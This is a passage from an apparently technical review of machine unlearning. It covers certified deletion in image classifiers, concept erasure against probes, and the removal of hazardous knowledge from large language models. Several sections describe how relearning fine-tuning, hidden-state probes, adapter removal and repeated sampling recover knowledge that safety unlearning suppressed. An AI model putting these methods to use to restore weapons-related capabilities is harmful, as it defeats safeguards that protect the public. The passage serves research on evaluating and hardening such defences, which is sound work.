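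With both changes, the accuracy loss was much smaller. After deleting one CIFAR-10 class, the network was 96.2% accurate on the retained training images, compared with 100% for retraining, and the procedure took less than a minute instead of 46. SalUn, which has no certificate, was 99.8% accurate. The networks tested were a ResNet-18, a ViT-Tiny and a fully connected network with 4.4 million weights for handwritten digits. The tests used δ = 0.00001 and a range of values for ε.

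Estimating the distance would be a serious obstacle for a large backbone, because ten pairs require 20 training runs and even one run costs too much, which was the reason for avoiding retraining. A developer could reuse the estimate for later requests of the same kind, but would need a new one if the pattern of deletions changed. Tailoring the noise to the particular deleted example might reduce the noise further. Benarroch and colleagues could fully certify this tailoring under noisy training only for ridge regression, and they name non-linear training as the main obstacle for deep networks.

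An earlier method, from *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), keeps the Newton step. It adds a large constant to the curvature so that the step always exists, limits the length of the weights, and sets the noise according to a bound on the remaining error. A ResNet-18 for house numbers scored 92.9% on test images after removal and 93.3% after retraining, and removal was more than ten times faster than retraining.

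The certificates behind such results are very weak. When Zhang and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the guarantee, they fixed ε at 1,000 in one experiment, where the permitted factor e^ε has 435 digits, and δ at 0.1 in another. The error bound needs constants for how fast the network's gradient and curvature can change. Nobody can calculate useful values for a real network, so Zhang and colleagues set the constants by hand and acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise. The smallest bound they report for their CIFAR-10 network is 43.8. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that bound would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 212 to every weight, while trained weights are usually well below 1.

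The hospital couldn't run any of these procedures on a downloaded backbone, because they all need the developer's training data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) offer a partial workaround in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*. They estimate the curvature from a surrogate dataset that resembles the original, and add more noise the more the two datasets differ. However, their proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out deep networks, and requires the exact statistical distance between the datasets, which an operator has to estimate in practice.

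### Collapsing the forgotten class into the others

Some methods without certificates work directly on the features. Jeon and colleagues propose COLA ("collapse and align"), which needs only the retained data. In the collapse phase, it trains the backbone to pull the features of retained images in the same class together and push different classes apart. This tightens the retained classes' clusters, and the forgotten class's features tend to move into them because the training no longer keeps those features together. In the alignment phase, ordinary training on the retained classes fits the backbone and head to each other again.

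| | CIFAR-10, one class, retrained | CIFAR-10, one class, COLA | ImageNet, five classes, retrained | ImageNet, five classes, COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information difference index | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy on retained training images | 100% | 100% | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| Test accuracy | 95.6% | 95.4% | 75.9% | 76.2% |
| Time | 155 min | 5 min | 44 hours | 3 hours |

These results are close to those of retraining on every measure, with little loss of accuracy. That is enough for a developer who wants to remove the influence of a class's images, but not for the radiologists, who need more than a match with retraining.

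### Tying the head to the class means

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* tries to go further by preventing the head from turning away from the forgotten class, which is the easier option that most unlearning methods take. At the start of each pass through the data, it sets each class's weight vector to the average features of that class, measured from the common centre and scaled to length 1. It then freezes the head while an existing unlearning method trains the backbone, so the method can make progress only by moving the features.

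The table shows test accuracy after forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, averaged over the ten classes.

| Method | Retained classes | Forgotten class, own head | Forgotten class, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 94.7% | 0% | 77.4% |
| Random labels | 92.9% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Random labels, class-mean head | 94.3% | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| SCRUB | 91.4% | 0% | 74.8% |
| SCRUB, class-mean head | 92.5% | 33.8% | 60.7% |
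| UNSIR | 91.8% | 0.5% | 85.3% |
| UNSIR, class-mean head | 91.8% | 12.9% | 31.2% |

The networks with class-mean heads forget less, judged by their outputs. With random labels, the network still recognises the class four times out of five. An operator can fix this afterwards by deleting the class's column from the head, which is much easier than fixing the features.

The probe results vary a lot. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes them as consistently below those of the retrained network, but random labels and SalUn are exceptions on CIFAR-10. NegGrad+ hardly changed, going from 67.1% to 68.0%. UNSIR improved most and also did well on harder datasets. Its probe accuracy was 35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85% for retraining, and 27% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 46%. On Tiny-ImageNet, though, its accuracy on the retained classes was 60.8%, about four points below the original network's.

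UNSIR with a class-mean head comes closer than COLA to what the radiologists want, because it makes the class harder to find than it is after retraining. The evidence covers linear probes and class means at the last layer. Someone who downloads the network could still try a non-linear probe or an earlier layer, and the fixed head puts no direct constraint on earlier layers.

### Erasing a concept from linear probes

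The privacy officer can get a proof about sex if she limits it to linear probes. Belrose and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *LEACE* (2023). It makes the smallest change to the features, on average, that leaves each of them uncorrelated with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the same as giving both groups equal average features. No linear probe can then get a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the logistic loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the change removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates, where every direction has equal variance. Suppose again that one feature is an X-ray's brightness, b, and another is b for women and b + 1 for men. LEACE changes the second feature to b + 0.5 for everyone, which removes sex but keeps brightness. A related method, SPLINCE, also preserves the features' correlation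 with the label that the head has to predict.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover non-linear probes. In the earlier example, where two features have matching signs only for men, both sexes already have the same averages, so LEACE changes nothing and a small neural network can still predict sex. Even the best linear rule keeps its 75% accuracy, because the guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that equal overall averages can hide differences within groups. A feature might be higher for men among patients with collapsed lungs and lower for men among healthy patients, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can infer sex from the feature. The guarantee also applies only to the data distribution used to compute the change, so X-rays from another hospital may still reveal sex.

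LEACE suits the hospital's stored features because the hospital can erase information about sex from them before anyone else gets access. It doesn't address a backbone that anyone can download and run without the erasure step. The hospital calculates the LEACE correction from its own archive, so a patient's deletion request has to cover the correction as well as the head.

### What a concept certificate would have to cover

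A certificate for the whole network would not fill this gap, however strong it was, because it would still compare the updated network with a retrained one. Suppose a developer deletes every fracture X-ray, and a probe could recognise fractures at least 70% of the time on any network retrained without them. This is plausible because probes have found the missing class in networks that had never seen it. The probability that the probe's accuracy falls below 70% on a retrained network is then zero, so the certificate allows this to happen on the updated network with probability at most δ. A stronger certificate, with a smaller δ, therefore makes it more certain that the probe can still recognise fractures using the updated network.

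A certificate about a concept would instead have to limit what a user can do with the network, and to specify four things about that user:

- **Probes.** LEACE covers linear ones. Making the features statistically independent of the concept, as some methods try to do, would cover every probe at that layer.
- **Layers.** Someone with the weights can read any layer, or several at once, so a proof about the last layer isn't enough for a published backbone.
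- **Later training.** A user can also change the weights. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* cites work by Suriyakumar and colleagues in which fine-tuning an image generator on seemingly unrelated pictures brought back erased content.
- **Data.** A probe with 5,000 labelled images can find a class that one with 100 mostly misses. The user may also have other models, including an old copy of the backbone from before the change.

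The certificate can't allow unlimited amounts of all four. With enough labelled X-rays and computing power, a user could train a new network to recognise fractures and ignore the backbone entirely. The sensible comparison is therefore with the same user starting from an untrained network. For every attack A in a stated class, using at most m labelled examples and a fixed amount of computing, the certificate would promise that

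accuracy of A with the backbone ≤ accuracy of A with an untrained network + τ

where τ is a small margin. An attack here means a choice of layers, probe and further training.

None of the methods above proves such a bound for a deep network. The bound would also be hard to meet without making the backbone less useful. The hospital wants features that help it learn to recognise collapsed lungs from a few labelled X-rays, and those features are likely to help with fractures too.

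## What this means for large language models

A large language model has the same two parts as the hospital's X-ray classifier. Its backbone turns each token (a word or piece of a word), together with everything before it, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A linear output layer then turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Developers often add small parts of their own to a frozen language model, and they can delete training examples exactly from several of these parts. But people worried about weapons want the model to lose a whole field of knowledge, and that knowledge is in the backbone.

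### Small parts on a frozen language model

Suppose the hospital wants to sort radiology reports into urgent and routine. It runs each report through a frozen language model and trains a classifier on the hidden state at the last token. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a two-class head has 8,194 parameters, including one constant per class. The schemes for logistic and ridge heads apply unchanged. The matrix for a Newton step has 67 million entries and takes about half a gigabyte, and a ridge head's ledger is a quarter of that size. The hospital can certify that a report has been deleted from the head, and the certificate covers the whole system if the language model never trained on that report.

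The hospital could also skip training and put a few labelled reports in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The weights don't change, but taking a patient's report out of the prompt isn't always exact deletion. Suppose the hospital groups its reports into ten clusters and puts the most central report of each cluster in the prompt. Even if the patient's report is not among the ten, it may have shifted a cluster's centre and so changed which report the hospital picked. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) therefore requires the operator to choose the examples again as if the deleted report had never existed. Its method, ERASE, selects examples by clustering, and the computation needed for a deletion doesn't depend on the size of the model or the dataset. However, the model must read a longer prompt for every query.

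Adapters are small trained additions to a frozen network. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Setting either thin matrix to zero restores the original layer.

Exact deletion from adapters builds on the SISA framework, which *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. The operator divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each shard, one slice at a time, saving a checkpoint after every slice. To delete an example, the operator retrains that shard's model without the example, starting from the last checkpoint before the slice that contained it.

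Storing that many copies of a language model would take too much space. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) instead trains a different LoRA layer on each slice, so that layer 1 depends on slice 1, layer 2 on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If the patient's report is in slice 3 of 8, the operator switches off layers 3 to 8. Layers 1 and 2 never depended on her report, so the deletion is exact and immediate, and one stored model replaces eight checkpoints. But each deletion can reduce accuracy. Deleting data from a random slice switches off an average of 4.5 of the eight layers, and deleting data from slice 1 switches off all of them.

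In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) call such guarantees verifiable, because the remaining model was never trained on the deleted data. They add that the approach can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. It also covers only the fine-tuning data, since it leaves the pretrained model unchanged. A patient who doubts that the hospital retrained its adapter might ask for a cryptographic proof. *VeriLoRA* (2025) can prove that an operator carried out a LoRA fine-tuning run correctly, without revealing the weights or the data, but the proof doesn't cover what the base model had already learned.

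### The output layer

A full Newton step for certified removal is impractical on the output layer of a large language model, even though that layer is already a linear head. With the hidden states fixed, the loss is convex, as it is for any logistic head. But Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 output weights for each of its 128,256 tokens, or about 525 million in all, so a Newton step uses a matrix with 525 million rows and as many columns. In double precision, that matrix would fill 2.2 billion gigabytes, and a computer doing a billion billion operations per second would need more than four years to invert it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, consider full curvature matrices infeasible for language models and estimate only the diagonal.

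The total noise also grows with the number of weights. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(r² + σ²d) on the expected distance between the noisy weights and the retrained ones, where r is the error before noise, σ the noise per weight and d the number of weights. For the same σ, the noise vector is about 91σ long in the two-class head and 22,900σ in the output layer. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because the noise in any one token's score doesn't depend on how many other tokens there are.

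An operator could probably handle the Hessian's size by using conjugate gradients, which can find the Newton step without building the matrix. A ridge regression head would be easier still, because all its outputs share the same matrix S, so the stored statistics would take 4.3 gigabytes in total. However, developers don't train output layers with squared error, and a ridge head might predict text badly.

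A large language model's backbone, which computes the hidden states, is trained on the same data as its output layer. Suppose a developer pretrained the model on text that included a patient's 500-token report. The report gave the output layer about 500 training examples, one per token, and also helped train the backbone. Removing the influence of those examples from the output layer leaves the backbone unchanged, so no useful guarantee can cover both parts unless the developer trained the backbone with differential privacy. A certificate for the output layer also assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss, and pretraining usually stops well short of it.

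### Adapters that suppress knowledge

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter designed to make a frozen language model forget. The adapter is a square matrix U inserted at selected points in the model. U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The method then adjusts U to push the hidden states of the forget set away from states that favour the original answers, using only directions that barely affect the retained text.

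Wang and colleagues point out that removing the adapter restores the original computation. This is convenient if the operator changes its mind, but it also lets anyone with the files undo the unlearning. The operator could prevent this by multiplying the adapter's matrix U into the weights just before it, which leaves no separate adapter to remove. That wouldn't help if the original model is public, because anyone could download it.

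A limited certificate is possible for an adapter in a single layer. The formula for U depends on the forget set only through sums over its tokens, so the operator could subtract a text's contribution exactly, as with a ridge head. The certificate would cover the data used to build the adapter, but not the knowledge the adapter suppresses.

### Why hazardous knowledge has no forget set

A developer may want a language model to lose knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Researchers usually test for this loss with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The questions are proxies for dangerous abilities and don't identify the documents from which a model learned the answers.

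Nobody could make a complete list of the documents that taught a model a particular fact. The model may have picked it up from a textbook, a review article or an online forum, or combined it from several harmless sources. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers usually turn a request about a person, book or ability into a request about samples by assembling texts on the subject. Ataee and Triantafillou count WMDP as a test of concept removal, not example deletion. Without an agreed list, the retrained reference model is undefined, because nobody can say which documents to leave out of its training data.

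Hazardous knowledge also overlaps with ordinary science. Ataee and Triantafillou applied a popular unlearning method, RMU, to Llama 3.1 8B. RMU pushes the hidden states of hazardous text towards a random vector. Accuracy on WMDP's biology and security questions fell by 48% of its original value, but accuracy on ordinary questions about virology, college biology and computer security also fell, by 28%.

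A language model's output layer has no column for hazardous knowledge, unlike the X-ray head, which has one for fractures. A dangerous answer consists mostly of ordinary words that the model also needs for other answers. Producing those words in the right order depends on the hidden states, which the backbone computes.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's output can hide information that its hidden states still contain. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the predictions unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Suppose the hidden state's position along some direction v depends on the answer to a sensitive question. If a step along v changes every score by the same amount, give or take ε, the next token carries very little information about the answer, at most ε² · Var(μ). Here μ is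 the average position along v for a given answer. But the hidden state contains at least

½ log₂(1 + N(μ)/τ²) bits

where τ² is the variance of the noise along v and N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread. If μ follows a bell curve, N(μ) is its variance. With a variance three times that of the noise, the hidden state contains at least one bit, even if ε is zero and the output reveals nothing. The output layer's weights don't appear in this formula, so changing them can't remove the information, just as no change to the X-ray head could alter what a probe finds in the features.

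### Probing unlearned language models

Some unlearned models seem, from their answers, to have forgotten almost everything they were meant to forget. In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that weaken a frozen model's attention to sensitive words earlier in the text. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 71.9% to 27.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 76.1% to 29.4% in Qwen3-14B. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell by only four or five points.

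Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the hidden states of models treated with other methods. For each layer, they trained a new output layer on 80% of the forgotten material and used it to answer questions about the other 20%. They did this with three models and datasets:

- Llama 3.2 1B, on biographies of invented authors from a benchmark called TOFU
- Llama 2 7B, on news articles from a benchmark called MUSE
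- Zephyr 7B, on WMDP's biology questions, rewritten to need full answers

With almost every method, the new output layers recovered more than the unlearned models' own answers revealed. On WMDP, three methods scored close to zero when a language model graded their answers for hazardous content, yet the probes still extracted a substantial amount. RMU had looked best on the multiple-choice version, with 31.2% against about 42% for two rivals, and had passed an earlier test with linear probes, but it leaked more than those rivals in this test.

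Each probe had more than 100 million weights, so some of what it appeared to recover may have come from its own training. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, and a probe trained on 16 of them could pick up hints about the other four. Running the same probe on a model that was never trained on these authors would show how large this effect is.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) avoids most of this problem. It made a model unlearn a different set of authors and derived a steering direction from the resulting change in the hidden states. Applying this direction to the model that had unlearned the real forget set recovered more than half of the lost performance in English and part of it in other languages. The direction contained none of the facts in that set, so the unlearned model must still have had many of them. The recovery figure is a worst case, because the experimenters chose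 the steering strength that worked best.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, also tested whether a probe generalises, by training a linear classifier on the hidden states of several passages that a model had memorised and applying it to a memorised passage left out of the classifier's training. It detected memorisation in every model they tried. One version of their method for suppressing this signal reduced the performance of a newly trained linear probe to chance in the middle layers, but also somewhat reduced the model's abilities.

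Leftover information of this kind seems to matter in practice. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, the knowledge left in the hidden states correlated strongly with the success of two attacks that try to restore it. The paper proposes measuring this leftover knowledge as a routine check.

### Training the knowledge back in

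A relearning attack trains an unlearned model a little further to test whether the forgotten knowledge returns. If the attacker trains on the test answers, a good score isn't evidence that the model had kept that knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore split the forgotten material into two parts that share as little information as possible. They made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn both parts, trained it again on one (80% of the material) and tested it on the other. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions.

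| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers away from their original directions. Both MLP Breaking and RMU looked successful until the relearning attack restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

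Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which unlearning moves the hidden states. A few directions account for most of the variation between texts, and ordinary unlearning mostly acts on those. In their analysis, relearning for T steps reverses a share of the change along direction k equal to about

1 − e^(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, MCU, removes the dominant directions from the hidden states before calculating the unlearning loss. CIR, an earlier technique, removes them from the weight updates.

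The last row of the table is among the best evidence for unlearning. The model regained less than six points, ended close to chance and lost almost nothing on MMLU. But MCU did little without CIR, leaving MLP Breaking at 52.0% after relearning. RMU with CIR was also much weaker on biology, where accuracy rose from 27.9% to 47.6%.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that ordinary unlearning installs one shared "inhibitor" for everything on the forget list, so removing it for some facts removes it for all. They propose unlearning in stages, where the model first forgets part A of the data while training on part B, and then forgets both.

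In a small synthetic task, relearning B after ordinary unlearning raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A to only 30%. The protection worked in one direction, since relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. Layered unlearning also made Zephyr 7B more resistant to relearning, but training on raw text undid more of the unlearning than training on quiz questions did. A defence tested only against training on quiz questions may therefore look stronger than it is.

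Two other methods also reportedly resist relearning better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr 7B on WMDP's biology questions after three rounds of relearning. Accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO, a standard method that trains a model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget, but stayed at 26% with the paper's new method.

The other is PARS, from Reisizadeh and colleagues, which trains probes alongside the model and penalises whatever the probes can extract. After relearning on news articles, NPO scored 41.5 for word-for-word recall and PARS scored 26.8, compared with 56.3 for the original model. The paper's text reports a 61% reduction for PARS relative to SAM, another method built to resist relearning, but its table gives 41.3 for SAM, which makes the reduction about 35%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning.

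Resistance to relearning can also be a sign of damage. Ataee and Triantafillou ran a brief relearning attack on WMDP against eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The model regained 27 percentage points when unlearned with RMU, but at most about one with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on hazardous text. However, gradient ascent had also made the model roughly a thousand times worse at predicting ordinary text by their measure.

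Milder damage is easier to overlook. *SAUL* (2026) compared four methods that all reduced WMDP accuracy to about 25%. One, which was designed to resist relearning, scored 41% on MMLU, while the other three scored about 54%.

### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, a developer can leave hazardous text out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for biology with possible military uses. The filtered models kept their general abilities and scored low on a test of knowledge about biological threats. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing material.

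Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the 20% of the text that was most medical and trained models of up to a billion parameters from scratch on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method adds one step that trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed and counted the fine-tuning tokens it needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the count in millions.

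| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining became more effective as the models grew, while applying RMU afterwards added little at any size. In the largest model, suppression hardly affected how well it predicted general text, but it hurt performance on biology questions slightly more than filtering alone did. Even its 2.09 million tokens correspond to only about 400 articles of 5,000 tokens each, which is little work for a determined attacker.

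The filtered models in this table needed only about 0.1 million tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million, probably because the two papers measured different things. A model can quickly pick up PubMed's style and vocabulary, which makes it better at predicting the articles, but it probably needs far more text to learn the facts that an exam tests.

Developers can filter training data without a perfect list of what to remove, because a classifier can remove too much and still usually leave enough general text to train a capable model. But filtering comes too late for models already in use, and a model trained on filtered data can still use any documents a user puts in its prompt.

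### What users can access

Whether leftover knowledge is dangerous depends on how users access the model. If they can only send text and read the answers, they can't read the hidden states, and suppressing the output may be enough. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that unlearning should aim for statistical control of outputs. It also warns against giving the same fixed reply to every forgotten question, because that would reveal which questions the operator wanted forgotten.

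Users who have only text access can still ask the same question repeatedly. On TOFU, NPO's single answers revealed the forgotten fact 19% of the time, but when Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers per question, the leakage score rose to 76%. For PARS, it rose from 13% to 74%. A model never trained on these facts would also get some answers right in 64 attempts, so not all of this leakage is retained knowledge. An operator can limit repeated questions and screen both questions and answers, with or without unlearning.

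Some operators also sell embeddings, which are usually hidden states or averages of them. Users can train their own probes on these embeddings, so changes to the output layer no longer protect anything. The results from the middle layers apply only if the operator also returns embeddings from those layers.

A fine-tuning service allows relearning, although the operator can inspect the training data and refuse suspicious jobs. Inspection won't catch everything, because fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning, as Fan and colleagues found in work that Xiao and colleagues cite.

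Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can do all of this in private, remove any adapters, and take as long as they like. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Resistance to relearning matters most for these open-weight models, which Xiao and colleagues estimate are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. The relearning experiments above tested unlearned models against only a particular amount of training on particular data, so a longer or better attack might still succeed.

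### Certificates proposed for language models

Some proposals certify the deletion of listed training examples. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) aims for exact deletion in billion-parameter language models by replaying the training run deterministically. In principle, a developer could also apply the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues to a language model, if the damage from the noise is acceptable. Neither approach helps remove hazardous knowledge unless someone can first list the examples the model learned it from.

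Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want operators to be able to show users evidence of deletion. They measure a gap by subtracting each answer token's log-probability under the unlearned model from its log-probability under the original, then averaging over the answer. A large gap means the answer is much less likely under the unlearned model. If existing unlearning leaves the gap too small, they train the model until the gap reaches about 6, which makes a typical token roughly 400 times less likely.

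The audit result is weak evidence for the user, because only the operator has both models and can calculate the gap, and because the extra training directly optimises the number that the audit reports. The deployed system also still contains the original model. It drafts each answer with that model, uses the gap to check for content that was meant to be forgotten, and generates a new draft if the check fails. Anyone who obtained the system's files would therefore have the original model, with all its knowledge.

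Other guarantees concern how often a model gives unwanted answers. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) works with predictors that return a set of possible answers, which should usually include the correct answer for retained inputs and usually omit it for forgotten ones. The proof covers only these prediction sets, and it assumes that the data to be forgotten and the calibration data are like random draws from the same source.

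*FROC* (2025) adapts similar formulas to language models. It uses the model's behaviour on a reference set outside the forget set to calculate an upper bound on a combined measure of poor forgetting and lost ability. The bound should hold with probability of about 1 − δ. *FROC* presents it as an approximation and uses it to choose between unlearning settings. Like the guarantee for prediction sets, the bound doesn't cover hidden states or further training.

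The closest thing to a concept certificate is for image generators. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers a system that steers prompts away from a forbidden concept and then generates an image. Classifiers check for failures at both stages, and the certificate gives an upper bound on the true failure rate by adding margins to the measured rate for sampling error and classifier mistakes. The sampling margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality: after n independent tests, the true rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 tests and 99% confidence, ε is about 1.5 percentage points.

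A similar certificate for a language model's answers would help an operator who keeps the model on a server, but it would apply only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. An attacker can look for unusual questions and keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.
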